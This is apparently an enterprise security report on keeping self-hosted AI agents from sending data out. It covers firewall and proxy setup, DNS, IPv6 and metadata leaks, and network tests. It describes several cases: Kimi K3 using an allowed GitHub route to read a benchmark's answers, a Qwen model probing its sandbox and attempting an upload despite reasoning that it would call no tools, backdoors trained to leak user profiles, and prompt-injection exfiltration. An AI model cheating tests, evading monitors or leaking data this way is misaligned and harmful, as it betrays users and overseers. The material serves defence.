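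A host firewall is more flexible, since it can filter by address, port or user account, but its strength depends on where it runs. ccvm, a tool that runs agents in virtual machines, installs its firewall inside the agent's own machine. An agent with root there could delete the rules, so ccvm removes the agent's administrator rights whenever an allowlist is in force. But the UK AI Security Institute advises against relying on a non-root account to contain an adversarial model, because a capable model may gain root in its container. The firewall is safer on the host, outside anything the agent can administer.

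Rules made with iptables, a long-established Linux firewall tool, can also be lost at reboot unless the administrator saves them, according to seunghyeonlab's *Network Sandbox for Claude Code Agents* (2026). The same post shows a log of connections blocked from a coding agent. The destinations belonged to Fastly, Cloudflare and Amazon's storage service, probably because the agent was trying to install packages its user had not asked for. Such services host many unrelated sites at the same addresses, so a firewall that allows an address for one site usually allows the others too.

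Cloud network rules sit in the provider's network, so someone with root access on the rented machine cannot change them, but anyone with enough rights in the customer's cloud account can. A policy can also be in place without blocking anything. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes an outbound policy for agents on Microsoft's Foundry service that blocks calls in enforced mode but only logs them in audit mode. *Configure network controls* (Microsoft) describes another Microsoft agent service, where administrators can send some kinds of traffic, including traffic to package registries, code repositories and remote tool servers, along a path that Microsoft manages instead of through the customer's own network. That traffic does not pass through the customer's firewall, so even strict firewall rules would not block it.

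The allowlist proxy comes last because its purpose is to let some traffic out. It is also the most precise method. As *Proxy agents* (2026) explains, a firewall that allows connections to an AI provider allows every possible call to that provider, with any credential. A web proxy can allow or block requests by host name, method, path and content. It can also add a password or key to an approved request, so the sandbox never holds the real one. By default, METR's proxy accepts only requests that fetch data, with an exception that lets an agent copy a code repository from GitHub but not upload to one. METR cautions that these rules do not limit what a permitted request can carry in its address or headers.

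Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that filters by URL path has to decrypt it. METR's software installs the proxy's certificate authority in the sandbox, which makes programs there accept the proxy as the site they requested. It also sets environment variables that direct programs to the proxy, but some programs ignore them, including certain Java clients and the remote-login tool ssh. Unless a separate block makes their connections fail, these programs connect directly to the internet and don't appear in the proxy's log.

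### Paths left open by mistake

Many sandboxes start with an open network. Novita's *Sandbox internet access* states that the company's hosted sandboxes have internet access unless customers turn it off. Inspect, by contrast, cuts off the network when it generates a container configuration itself. But a configuration supplied by the user completely replaces the generated one, including the line that cut off the network. Docker Compose, which reads the file, then applies its own default, which allows outbound internet access. An administrator who writes a file just to raise a memory limit could therefore put the sandbox online.

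#### Name resolution

A sandbox that cannot open web connections may still leak small amounts of information through the Domain Name System (DNS) if it can use the company's resolver, the server that looks up the numeric address for a site's name. When the resolver has no stored answer, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. The owner can then see the name that was looked up, and that name can contain data. Administrators often leave DNS open because many programs break without it.

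METR's default allows access to the cluster's DNS resolver, which is safe only if that resolver does not forward queries for outside names. Removing all network access from a container also closes this path. If the sandbox needs to reach certain named servers, ccvm looks up their addresses on the host machine before launch and writes them into a file in the virtual machine. On one of its stricter networks, METR answers the sandbox's lookups with placeholder addresses, and the proxy does the real lookup. Docker's agent sandboxes use an internal resolver that applies the network policy. They also block ping messages and, by default, UDP, the transport protocol that DNS normally uses.

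#### IPv6

Most current operating systems use two addressing systems, IPv4 and the newer IPv6. iptables filters only IPv4, so IPv6 needs a second set of rules in a companion tool. A machine can acquire an IPv6 address automatically from a router on its network, even if no administrator planned for one. Sites blocked over IPv4 may then remain reachable over IPv6. Administrators can prevent this by writing rules for both systems, which the newer tool nftables can hold in one table, or by switching IPv6 off. METR's proxy looks up only IPv4 addresses.

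#### The cloud metadata address

The large cloud providers give each rented machine a metadata service at a fixed address, `169.254.169.254`. Programs on the machine can use it without a password to look up details of their environment and, if the machine has a role in the customer's cloud account, to get temporary credentials for that role. A tool in a badly configured sandbox could request those credentials and gain whatever access the machine has, perhaps to every storage bucket in a project.

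A block on internet traffic may not cover the metadata address, because requests to it never go to the internet. On AWS, the security groups that customers use as a firewall don't filter these requests or queries to Amazon's DNS resolver. METR blocks the metadata address for every sandbox, along with a similar one that gives credentials to containers. Its proxy also refuses to connect to private or machine-local addresses, even if an allowed hostname resolves to one. Enterprises should do the same and, in case the block fails, give the machine's cloud role as few permissions as possible.

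#### Telemetry, licence checks and downloads

Serving software opens some connections by itself. For example, vLLM collects anonymous usage statistics by default, though administrators can turn this off with an environment variable. Crash reports need more care than usage counts because they can include part of the text the program was processing. METR's system sends its own telemetry to the monitoring services Datadog and Sentry but doesn't let experiments add either one to their allowlists, probably because a host that accepts diagnostic data would also accept data from a sandbox. A sandbox with access to the whole internet can still reach both services.

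Licence checks are harder to switch off. NVIDIA's software for sharing a graphics card among virtual machines must get a licence from a server. NVIDIA offers that server as a cloud service, but customers can also install one on their own network, which suits a closed system better.

Downloads are probably the most common problem. If a model server is started with a model's public name instead of a local folder, it will try to download the files from Hugging Face. The same can happen with tokenizers (the files that define how to cut text into tokens), container images and tool binaries. If outbound traffic is blocked, the server fails to start, and a hurried administrator may add a broad rule allowing outbound traffic to get it running and forget to remove it. It is better to download everything once on a separate machine, record a hash of each file, copy the files to an internal store and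 start the server in offline mode.

### Bartlett's two silent failures

Bartlett, who publishes the newsletter InsiderLLM, tested several ways to block a local coding agent's outbound traffic after news in late October that a Qwen model had tried to upload a file from a sandbox. He ran the tests on Ubuntu 24.04 machines with a stand-in for the agent. His longer guide, *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, reports that two of the setups looked correct but were not.

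The first used systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. An administrator can restrict a service through its configuration. The setting `IPAddressDeny=` blocks chosen addresses, and `PrivateNetwork=` should hide every network interface except loopback, as Linux Audit's *PrivateNetwork setting* explains. Bartlett used both in services managed by an ordinary user's copy of systemd rather than the system-wide copy that runs as root. In each case the agent reached the internet as if the setting were absent, and only one of the two failures produced a log entry.

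The likely explanation is a lack of privilege, since cutting a process off from the network requires rights that an ordinary user may not have. Arch Linux's manual says that some related settings work in per-user services only if the kernel lets ordinary users create namespaces, which Ubuntu restricts. OpenClaw's documentation describes a sandbox that runs into the same restriction on Ubuntu. The sandbox's shell fails safely, refusing to start and printing an error, but in Bartlett's tests the service started without the protection. Missing kernel features could also explain why `IPAddressDeny=` failed, since Ctrl blog's *systemd application firewalls by example* says that systemd's firewall settings depend on features that some systems lack. The settings should go in a system service, and even there an administrator should confirm that they work.

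The second setup was an nftables rule that accepted traffic from every user except the agent and refused the rest. It blocked the agent as intended, but it also interfered with the end of every other user's connections. When a program closes a connection, the kernel sends the last acknowledgements itself, and these packets no longer belong to any user, so the rule refused them. All of Bartlett's tests passed, and the rule stayed on his desktop for about six hours until he noticed the refusals in the kernel log.

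A rule that instead blocks only the agent's account avoids the problem with ownerless packets. But it gives up default-deny, because every other account keeps full access, including any that an administrator later creates for a new tool. That may be an acceptable compromise on a machine that people also use for other work. An enterprise has reason to run tools in their own container or virtual machine, where a default-deny rule can cover all traffic without affecting anyone else.

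### How Kimi K3 reached GitHub

In August 2026 the American security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. The model was supposed to solve a set of challenges inside a sandbox, but it downloaded the benchmark's public repository from GitHub and read the solutions.

*A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the failure to an allowlist intended for package maintenance. The list let the sandbox reach GitHub as well as the main Python and Debian package repositories, while most of the web remained blocked. *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (The Next Web, 2026) says less precisely that outbound internet access was left open. "Broke out" is also misleading, because the model used a connection that the rules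 allowed.

Frontier ran the test independently using Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Bloomberg article that Insurance Journal (2026) republished. The institute took no part, said the tool had no inherent vulnerability, and blamed the way Frontier had configured it. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) adds that Frontier had not intended to allow internet access. Some reports wrongly attribute the sandbox to the British government. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, places the tests in the UK.

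The institute seems to be right about the configuration, because if Frontier had only lost Inspect's safe default, the whole internet would have been open. Instead, somebody had chosen or inherited a list of permitted sites. The mistake is easy to make, since even a sample policy in Docker's documentation that is described as restricting an agent to package managers also permits GitHub. GitHub holds millions of repositories and anyone can create one, yet Docker says an agent under this policy cannot access arbitrary internet resources. An administrator who needs GitHub for one project can mirror that project internally, or use a proxy rule like METR's that allows only a named organisation's repositories.

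Frontier also argued that Kimi K3 lacked the internal restraint to leave the opening alone. That may be true, but an enterprise cannot rely on restraint it cannot verify. Bartlett's advice to fix the network instead of changing the model applies here too. Several American developers also disclosed that summer that their models had got out of test environments, and OpenAI traced one case at an outside evaluator to a misconfiguration that had left internet access open. Frontier recommends denying network access by default, keeping the allowlist minimal, and checking what the model did as well as its score.

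### An acceptance test

An administrator can check whether the block works by trying each forbidden path from inside the sandbox, using the agent's own account and tools. Reading the configuration is not enough, and it can mislead. For example, when METR's proxy is in use, the usual list of allowed domains is empty and the real list is in a separate policy. METR asks its users to check the final settings before a sensitive run, but notes that its system does not yet probe the sandbox automatically.

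Suppose the bank adds a coding agent that may install Python packages and read one internal code repository. The first step is to list every connection the system needs.

| Component | Connections it may open |
|---|---|
| Model server | None; it only answers the harness |
| Harness | Model server, staff login service, control channel of the tool sandbox |
| Tool sandbox | The proxy |
| Proxy | Internal package mirror, one internal code repository |

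An audit mode like Microsoft's helps with the inventory because it records what an agent tries to reach during normal work. The record will include connections that nobody needs, such as those for the uninvited installations in seunghyeonlab's log, so someone has to justify each entry before it goes on the allowlist.

The second step is to probe every path, whether it should be open or closed. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* recommends using a harmless public site as the target and writing down the expected result beforehand.

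| Probe | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Install a package from the internal mirror through the proxy | Succeeds |
| Open a harmless public website through the proxy | The proxy refuses, and its log records the attempt |
| Open the same site directly, by name and by numeric address | No connection |
| Open a public site over IPv6 | No connection |
| Look up an invented name under a domain that the bank owns | No query arrives at the bank's public name server |
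| Contact the cloud metadata address, from the tool sandbox and from the model server | No answer |
| Contact an internal database that is not in the inventory | No connection |
| Restart the model server and ask it a question | It starts from local files and answers, and the firewall log shows no outbound attempts |
| Open and close ordinary connections from another user's account | Both work, and the kernel log shows no refused packets |
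| List the account name and the names of stored credentials in the sandbox | A non-root account and no production credentials |

A failed connection is weak evidence that the block works, because the probing command may be missing from the sandbox or the public site may be down. The administrator should also run the probe from a machine with internet access, where it should succeed, and look for the refused attempt in a log kept outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot erase it. The probe from another user's account would have exposed Bartlett's faulty firewall rule if somebody had read the kernel log as well as the test results.

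Aident also recommends deciding in advance what will stop the test and who can cut the network. If a forbidden probe succeeds, that person should take the agent offline, correct the fault and rerun the whole list, since a new firewall rule can open or break something else.

The test needs repeating after every change to the allowlist, the tools, the model server, the container software or the kernel, and after every reboot, because unsaved firewall rules disappear. The allowlist will change most often, and the University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* describes a sensible routine for changing it. When an agent cannot reach a site, a developer reads the log to see what the policy blocked and why, and allows the site only if the project needs it. At the bank, the developer would also add the site to the inventory, change its expected result and rerun the probes. A short automatic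 run every night would catch changes that nobody reported, such as a new default in a software update.

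## Can the weights carry behaviour that sends data out?

Testing a sandbox's exits shows whether an open path exists, but not whether the model would try to use one. The weights cannot open a connection themselves, but researchers have trained open-weight models that reliably generate tool calls to send data out. It is much less certain that any developer has released such a model on purpose. Cohere raised this possibility about one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 26 October 2026, but its evidence fits an accident of training better than deliberate design.

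### The blocked upload

The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August as a preview of its next-generation architecture. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reports more than three million downloads from Hugging Face. Cohere was testing the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents do the work of a security analyst. According to Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, the task was to write a rule that detects a common attack in which the transfer tool curl downloads a script and the machine then runs it.

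The model had a terminal, as agents in such tests usually do. Instead of writing the rule, it listed the files in the temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read the machine's DNS settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing and print the response code, which would have shown whether the upload worked. The sandbox had no route to the internet, so the upload failed.

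Franzen points out that the string was fixed text. The command did not include the file listing or the DNS settings that the model had just read. Even on an open network, the upload would have revealed little more than that a machine at a certain address had run the command.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next generates written reasoning before it answers or acts. There it had concluded that it should give a brief acknowledgement and would call no tools. It had also referred to an earlier exchange that never took place. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) adds that Cohere sees this kind of invented history in about 1 percent of Qwen3.8's first responses, but could not link it to the upload.

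Cohere observed the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its evaluations. When Cohere reran the same prompt, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

### What the supplied commands measured

Cohere then looked for what had triggered the behaviour. Its researchers gave the model the opening of its own earlier output, ending in a partly written command, and let it continue the text hundreds of times. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model wrote the cloud metadata address in 23 to 36 percent of the completions. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to grab credentials. Another possibility is that the address is common in cloud documentation and security exercises, so a model partway through a network command on a security task would be quite likely to write it.

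The researchers next added the option that makes curl save a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent. An Alibaba file proxy was the most frequent of these hosts. The first increase is unsurprising because a download command needs an address. If every watchlist hit was also a web address, the watchlist's share of the addresses only doubled, from about one in eight to one in four.

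None of these percentages measures how often the model would contact such a host unprompted. For one type of command, that rate is a product:

P(host) = P(command begun) × P(host | command begun)

The researchers wrote the beginning of the command, so they measured only the last term. Suppose the model begins such a command by itself once in 10,000 calls, and 23 percent of those commands then name a watchlist host. The overall rate would be about one in 43,000 calls. The follow-up is still useful because it shows which addresses the model tends to produce once it has started a transfer. But the original upload attempt happened in an ordinary run in which nobody supplied a command.

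Cohere also reported that, in a separate offline test, the model tried to create a disk in memory without the necessary rights and, when the container blocked this, tried to make itself root inside a private namespace. This is a reason to restrict namespaces in an agent's container, as Cornelißen recommends, but it isn't evidence that the model was trying to send data anywhere.

### What critics dispute

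Cohere published a single trace of the incident, and according to Cornelißen it ends before the result of the upload command. Cohere is also the only source for the rate of one in 100,000. It released a script for repeating the follow-up, but the script only has the model continue text from just before the web address and does not execute anything. Outsiders can therefore check what the model writes after a strong hint, but not how often it acts without one. The 64 addresses generated in the follow-up included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and some placeholders, as well as Alibaba hosts.

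A more serious gap is that Cohere has published no equivalent results for Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Kimi or its own models. If other models also occasionally contact the clouds where their developers trained them, what Cohere found in a Qwen model is a general defect of agent training. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer whom Franzen quotes, asked whether a future Cohere model that generated code pointing back to Cohere's training environment would deserve the same suspicion.

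The bucket apparently does not exist. A user on X posted an error message indicating this, and VentureBeat got the same response when it sent a harmless request to the address. VentureBeat checked after Cohere's announcement, so its result doesn't show whether the bucket existed during the test, but it does make a working collection point less likely. Le Recul warns that somebody unconnected to the model could claim an unused address and receive any later upload.

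Cohere also has a commercial interest because it competes with Qwen, and in the same post it asks governments to set requirements for model provenance. These are good reasons to want independent evidence, but not to dismiss the trace, which Cohere released with the raw tokens.

Several critics said that the model was probably testing its own detection rule. One of them, who works in cybersecurity, suggested that it was trying to generate log entries to examine, which he called unnecessary and potentially unsafe but not necessarily malicious. This explanation is weak because the rule was about downloading and executing a script, and as Franzen notes, the model tried to upload something. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, thought the reaction was overblown and guessed that the behaviour was an artefact of training.

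Alibaba has not offered its own explanation. It was not immediately available for comment when AsiaOne published *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), and Le Recul reported on 31 October that the company still had not answered questions from VentureBeat and The Register. The closest thing to a replication is a separate investigation by Vals AI, which evaluates models. According to Le Recul, Vals AI found related behaviour in Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that fits on a good personal machine, but no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to extract sensitive data.

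### Invented addresses on users' machines

People who run Qwen models at home had noticed something similar two months earlier. InsiderLLM quotes three reports.

In August, a Hacker News user described a session with Qwen3.8-27B as a coding agent. The model named a documentation page to read, but then requested addresses on Alibaba's cloud storage, "16 times in total". The user guessed that these were links from its training. The developer wtogami recorded 367 such attempts by a quantised copy of Flash-Next and wrote a plugin to block them. He complained that every attempt leaks a trace identifier to a third party, although the model may well have invented the identifier too.

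The third report is a bug entry from an agent project called Crow, and its author does not say which model was running. A tool that renders web pages fetched 11 invented addresses from the internet. One address contained a fragment of the page the agent was building, but the author checked all 11 and found no secrets or other file content. Alibaba's server replied with an access error, which the model treated as frames of the scene it was working on.

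That fragment is the only real content known to have left a machine in any of these cases. In the users' reports, the models were trying to download files, not upload them as in Cohere's. Both identified models were also copies quantised by third parties, who could in theory have introduced the behaviour. But the host in the users' reports is the same Alibaba file proxy that appeared most often in Flash-Next's output in Cohere's follow-up, which suggests that the behaviour comes from Alibaba's own training.

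### Leftover or design

Developers train agents by having a model attempt many tasks in test environments and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. If Alibaba's environments kept their files in Alibaba Cloud buckets, the model's training would have included many transfers to bucket addresses. The model could later write a similar address where none belongs, much as a model may invent a plausible citation. InsiderLLM cites a study of 16 code-generating models in which open-source models invented an average of 21.7 percent of the software packages they named, and commercial models at least 5.2 percent.

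The addresses support this reading. They contain dates, request numbers and trace labels, like entries in an agent system's log. They also contain the name Routify. An internal Alibaba gateway that routes requests between models has the same name, and Qwen's coding tool lists three Routify hosts. However, the file proxy's hostname is not one of those three, and InsiderLLM found nothing public that connects it to them.

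Cohere's other reading is that somebody built the behaviour in. This is consistent with the model's behaviour, since it examined the machine before making contact, connected to its developer's own cloud, and requested confirmation that the transfer had worked. The meaningless string could also have been a first probe to find machines with an open route. But a designer who wanted data would presumably have made the model send some of what it had just collected to a bucket that existed, and is unlikely to have picked an address that names the company. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told The Register that Cohere has no evidence of a deliberate act and does not allege one.

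A leftover is therefore the much more likely explanation, though one trace is not enough to be sure. It could still do harm, because an agent with customer records in its prompt could put some of them in an invented address, just as the agent in the Crow report did with its page fragment.

### How many calls a test needs

An enterprise that wants to know whether its own model does this could simply run the model many times and watch. If the behaviour appears with probability p in each call, and calls are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n calls is

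P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in 100,000:

| Calls | Expected attempts | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 100 | Practically 100% |

At this rate, a test of 10,000 calls, which is large by most enterprises' standards, would miss the behaviour nine times out of ten. Cohere's normal re-run is also weak evidence, because almost every re-run would be normal. It rules out only that the prompt triggers an upload every time or nearly every time.

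The last row of the table matches Cohere's own warning, which Constantin relays, that an agent service with 10 million turns a week might produce as many as 100 of these attempts in that time. Cohere gives this rate as an upper limit, but the rate itself is uncertain. If the published trace is the only case Cohere saw, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for a single event runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times that rate. A service of that size might therefore see anywhere from two or three attempts a week to more than 500.

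By the same formula, if n calls produce no attempt, the enterprise can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 calls with no attempt, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 attempts a week on the same large service.

The risk probably varies from call to call, though the arithmetic assumes it is constant. The Hacker News user saw 16 attempts in one session, which would be close to impossible at Cohere's rate. The users' models were trying to fetch files, with different tools and in long conversations, so they met the conditions for the behaviour far more often than Cohere's benchmark did. An enterprise will learn more from a few thousand calls with its own harness and typical tasks than from a much longer run of a public benchmark. The arithmetic does not work at all for a deliberate backdoor, which may do nothing until somebody supplies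 the trigger.

### Agents that researchers trained to leak

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built such backdoors to measure how well they work. In their scenario, an attacker fine-tunes a legitimate open-weight model and publishes it as a specialist assistant for some profession. Users download it and run it on their own machines. The attacker never accesses those machines but controls a web server that looks like a source of documentation.

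The assistant needs two ordinary tools. One reads stored information about the user, such as name, location, contact details and earlier conversations. The other sends search requests to outside sources. When a question contains the trigger, a combination of everyday terms from the profession, the model reads the stored information and puts it in a request to the attacker's server that looks like a search. It also answers the question helpfully, so the user has no reason to be suspicious.

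Zhang and Pei trained backdoors into Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They targeted three groups of users: livestreamers, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. For each combination of model, group and trigger length, they asked 1,000 questions containing the trigger. They used 5,000 general questions to estimate false activations. The tools ran in a sandbox with invented user data.

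| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-Nemo | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation when the trigger was present | 94.3–98.2% | 95.2–98.6% | 96.2–98.8% |
| False activation, one-word trigger | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| False activation, five-word trigger | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| General chat score before the backdoor | 7.89 | 8.05 | 8.21 |
| Score after | 7.82 | 7.98 | 8.14 |

Activation here means the model generated the memory request and then a request to the attacker's server. The backdoor worked about equally well in models from Chinese, European and American developers, which supports Matsuoka's view that a developer's country is a poor guide to this risk. The attacker in this scenario is also someone other than the original developer.

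The attacker's server can also reply. Zhang and Pei trained a separate program to write replies that were relevant to the question but steered the conversation towards details the server had not yet received. They estimate that five turns would leak about 7.8 of the ten items in a user's profile. They call this an upper bound because it assumes the user keeps answering and the trigger stays in the conversation. Unlike the activation rates, this estimate was calculated from separately measured rates, not observed in five-turn conversations with people.

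The experiments show that this kind of backdoor is practical, not that any particular released model contains one. Matsuoka's scale of evidence separates three categories: demonstrations on models that researchers poisoned themselves, observations of released models, and confirmed incidents. Zhang and Pei's work is a demonstration and Cohere's trace is an observation of a released model; neither is a confirmed theft.

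### Where an implant can sit

The weights are only one place for a hidden instruction. Matsuoka describes a latent backdoor as a rule for the whole system:

p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1, and p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) otherwise

Here a is an output or action, x is the current conversation, e is the environment (including tool descriptions and retrieved documents), m is stored memory or configuration, and h is the harness. The trigger T equals 1 when its condition holds. The trained parameters shape both behaviours. A backdoor in the weights stores the rule in those parameters, but an attacker can produce the same switch through e, m or h without changing the weights the developer released.

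| Location | Who could put it there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone who fine-tunes, merges or quantises the model or poisons its training data | Replacing the weights with a clean version |
| Memory, document index or startup instructions | Anyone whose text the agent stores or retrieves | Deleting the entry, or restoring a copy from before it arrived |
| Plugin, tool description or harness configuration | The author of an extension, or anyone who can edit the configuration | Removing or reinstalling that component |

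A prompt injection in a single email differs from all of these because it does not have to persist, but it can become a stored implant if the agent saves the text to memory.

An investigator who finds a suspicious transfer in a log can tell these causes apart by changing one part at a time. They would first run the same weights with empty memory and a freshly installed harness, then run other weights with the original memory and harness. A few runs of the triggering question would be enough to identify a backdoor like Zhang and Pei's. Each comparison would take hundreds of thousands of calls for something as rare as the upload in Cohere's test, so the investigator would probably never find the cause.

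### How well detection works

Benchmark scores can't reliably reveal a backdoor of this type. In Zhang and Pei's experiments, scores fell by 0.07 points, only slightly more than the 0.03 to 0.06 variation between repeated runs of the same model. Chatting with the model is also unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the visible answers remain helpful.

Running the model as an agent and recording its tool calls is more promising, because the backdoors sometimes activated by mistake. At a false activation rate of 1 percent, about 300 ordinary questions give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one false activation. At 0.1 percent it takes about 3,000, a hundredth of what the behaviour in Cohere's test would require. The test works only if the harness offers both a memory tool and an outbound tool, and someone looks for a memory request followed by a request to an unfamiliar host. It would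 fail against a more careful attacker. Matsuoka's possible triggers also include dates, the name of an organisation and a state built up over several turns, and no test set can cover every combination.

Scanning the weights would avoid the need to guess the trigger, but there is little basis for relying on it. Zhang and Pei call for scanners that examine a model's tool calls as well as its text, but they did not test one. Further training by the enterprise is not a reliable fix either, since backdoors survived later safety training in earlier work they cite. Even a perfect scanner of weights would not check Matsuoka's other locations, and an agent with clean weights can pick up an implant after installation.

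Two common content filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did not stop the leak in Zhang and Pei's tests. There, the filters inspected the text that a search brought back, whereas the stolen data was in the outgoing request. When the attacker's server returned only relevant information, 99.2 percent of its replies reached the model through NeMo Guardrails and 98.8 percent through LLM Guard. For replies with an explicit instruction to ask for personal details, the rates were 40.3 and 27.1 percent. They rose to 86.7 and 81.2 percent once the attacker's program had rewritten the instruction as a neutral statement of fact.

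A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the upload in Cohere's sandbox, because the model had written that it would call no tools. Cohere concludes that a "reasoning trace is not a security boundary." Reasoning may still give useful warnings, but recording and checking the tool calls themselves is safer. Cornelißen observes that Cohere noticed the incident only because it could see the blocked calls.

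An enterprise can detect some backdoors by observing what they do, particularly crude ones, but it cannot establish beforehand that a set of weights has none. A signed file from a known developer is still preferable to an anonymous derivative because it rules out later alterations by others, though not faults the developer introduced.

### What a closed network does in either case

An enterprise that blocks outbound connections does not need to determine whether a model's behaviour is an accidental leftover or was designed. In Cohere's sandbox the connection failed, and it would have failed even if Alibaba had planned the upload, the bucket had existed, or the command had included the whole file listing. The same block would stop an agent from fetching the invented addresses that users reported.

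Blocking egress would also stop a backdoor like Zhang and Pei's from reaching the attacker's server, provided the block covers the search tool as well as the shell. They write that exposure is reduced by strict network controls or by an agent that searches only an offline document collection, though they did not measure by how much. They also say that strict allowlists for connectors, the links between an agent and outside services, reduce exposure in centrally hosted commercial products, whereas self-hosted agents commonly combine stored memory with unrestricted outbound search. An enterprise that moves to its own servers for secrecy may therefore become more exposed to this attack, unless it writes such an allowlist itself.

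The log of refused connections is also useful. After a refused upload to an unknown host, the enterprise should stop the agent and keep its full prompt, memory, tool calls and weight hashes, since a re-run may not reproduce the event. It should also check what else the agent did and whether it finished its task, since the model in Cohere's test tried the upload instead of writing the detection rule.

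## How does data leave through channels that are allowed?

A model that only summarises documents can work on a closed network, but most companies want agents that do more. A support agent has to send replies, a research assistant has to search the web, and a coding agent has to install packages, so administrators allow some outbound connections. Data can leave through these connections without breaking any firewall rule.

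An allowlist stops an agent from contacting unapproved servers, but it doesn't check what a request contains or which account will receive it. A large storage service or chat platform serves millions of customers from one domain name, and an attacker can open an account there as easily as the enterprise can. Approving such a domain can therefore satisfy two conditions in Matsuoka's formula, the path out and the receiver.

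### Seven kinds of permitted channel

| Channel | What the allowlist approves | Where the data can be |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and outside retrieval | The search provider | In the query, or in the address of a result that the tool opens |
| Email and chat | The mail server or chat service | In a message to the wrong recipient |
| Cloud storage through a private endpoint | The storage service | In a file written to another customer's storage |
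| Shared business software | The vendor's domain | In a record or upload under another customer's account |
| Package registries and code hosts | The registry or host | In a published package, or in the name of a requested one |
| Links and images in an answer | Often nothing, because the user's browser makes the request | In the address that the browser loads |
| Answers that a person carries out | Nothing | In the text |

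A private endpoint for cloud storage connects a company's network to the provider's storage service without crossing the public internet, but that service also holds other customers' files. On AWS, the endpoint's default policy allows requests to any customer's storage bucket if the request carries credentials that the bucket accepts. To limit requests to the company's own buckets, an administrator has to write a narrower policy that names the company's accounts.

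Agents mostly download from package registries, but public registries also accept uploads from anybody with an account. An agent can also hide data in the name of a package it requests, though this is less useful to an attacker because normally only the registry's operator sees the request. An internal read-only mirror stops both, provided it doesn't forward requests for unknown packages.

Locking down the server doesn't stop a user's browser from loading remote images in an answer. An employee's laptop is outside the sandbox and usually has ordinary internet access, so any data in the image address goes out with the request. 0DIN describes a test in which a planted key left Google's coding tool Antigravity this way. A chat page can prevent this by showing outside addresses as plain text and loading images only from the company's own server.

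### How an honest model becomes the sender

Zhang and Pei's backdoored models used a search tool to send data out. An attacker can get the same result from an unmodified model through prompt injection.

The model processes the whole prompt, including any retrieved documents, as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that process reliably gives the user's words more authority than text in a document written by a stranger. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls this context flattening. If a retrieved page contains an instruction to send data to an address, the model may generate a tool call to send it, which the harness then executes with the company's credentials.

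Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and somebody without that authority gets it to act on their behalf. Sandboxing offers little protection here because the tool is meant to make web requests.

### The Silent Egress experiments

Lan and colleagues at eBay measured how often such an attack succeeds. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on their own machine. Whenever a user mentioned a web address, the harness fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the prompt, which already contained an invented secret, such as an API key. The user always asked for a summary of the page. The page contained an instruction, disguised as a routine connectivity check, to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

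They put the instruction in the title, the description, the body or the text of a link, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

A request reached the researchers' server in 423 of 480 attack runs, or 88.1 percent. When the agent was told to send the whole secret, a request arrived in 238 of 240 runs, so the location of the instruction hardly mattered. When it was told to send pieces, a request arrived in 185 of 240. The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages. The final answer looked normal in 95 percent of the successful attacks, so a filter on the model's answers would have missed nearly all of them.

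Splitting the secret was meant to get past filters that examine one request at a time. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 26.3 percent of the split runs and in 96.7 percent of the others. Lan and colleagues present this as a gain in stealth. But their measure counts any fragment of the secret, so the low figure could also mean that a small model often sent something else by mistake.

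They then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, with the whole secret and the instruction in the body of the page. Each row covers 30 runs.

| Defence | Model attempted to send | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction to treat web content as data, not commands | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
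| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" and "api_key" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
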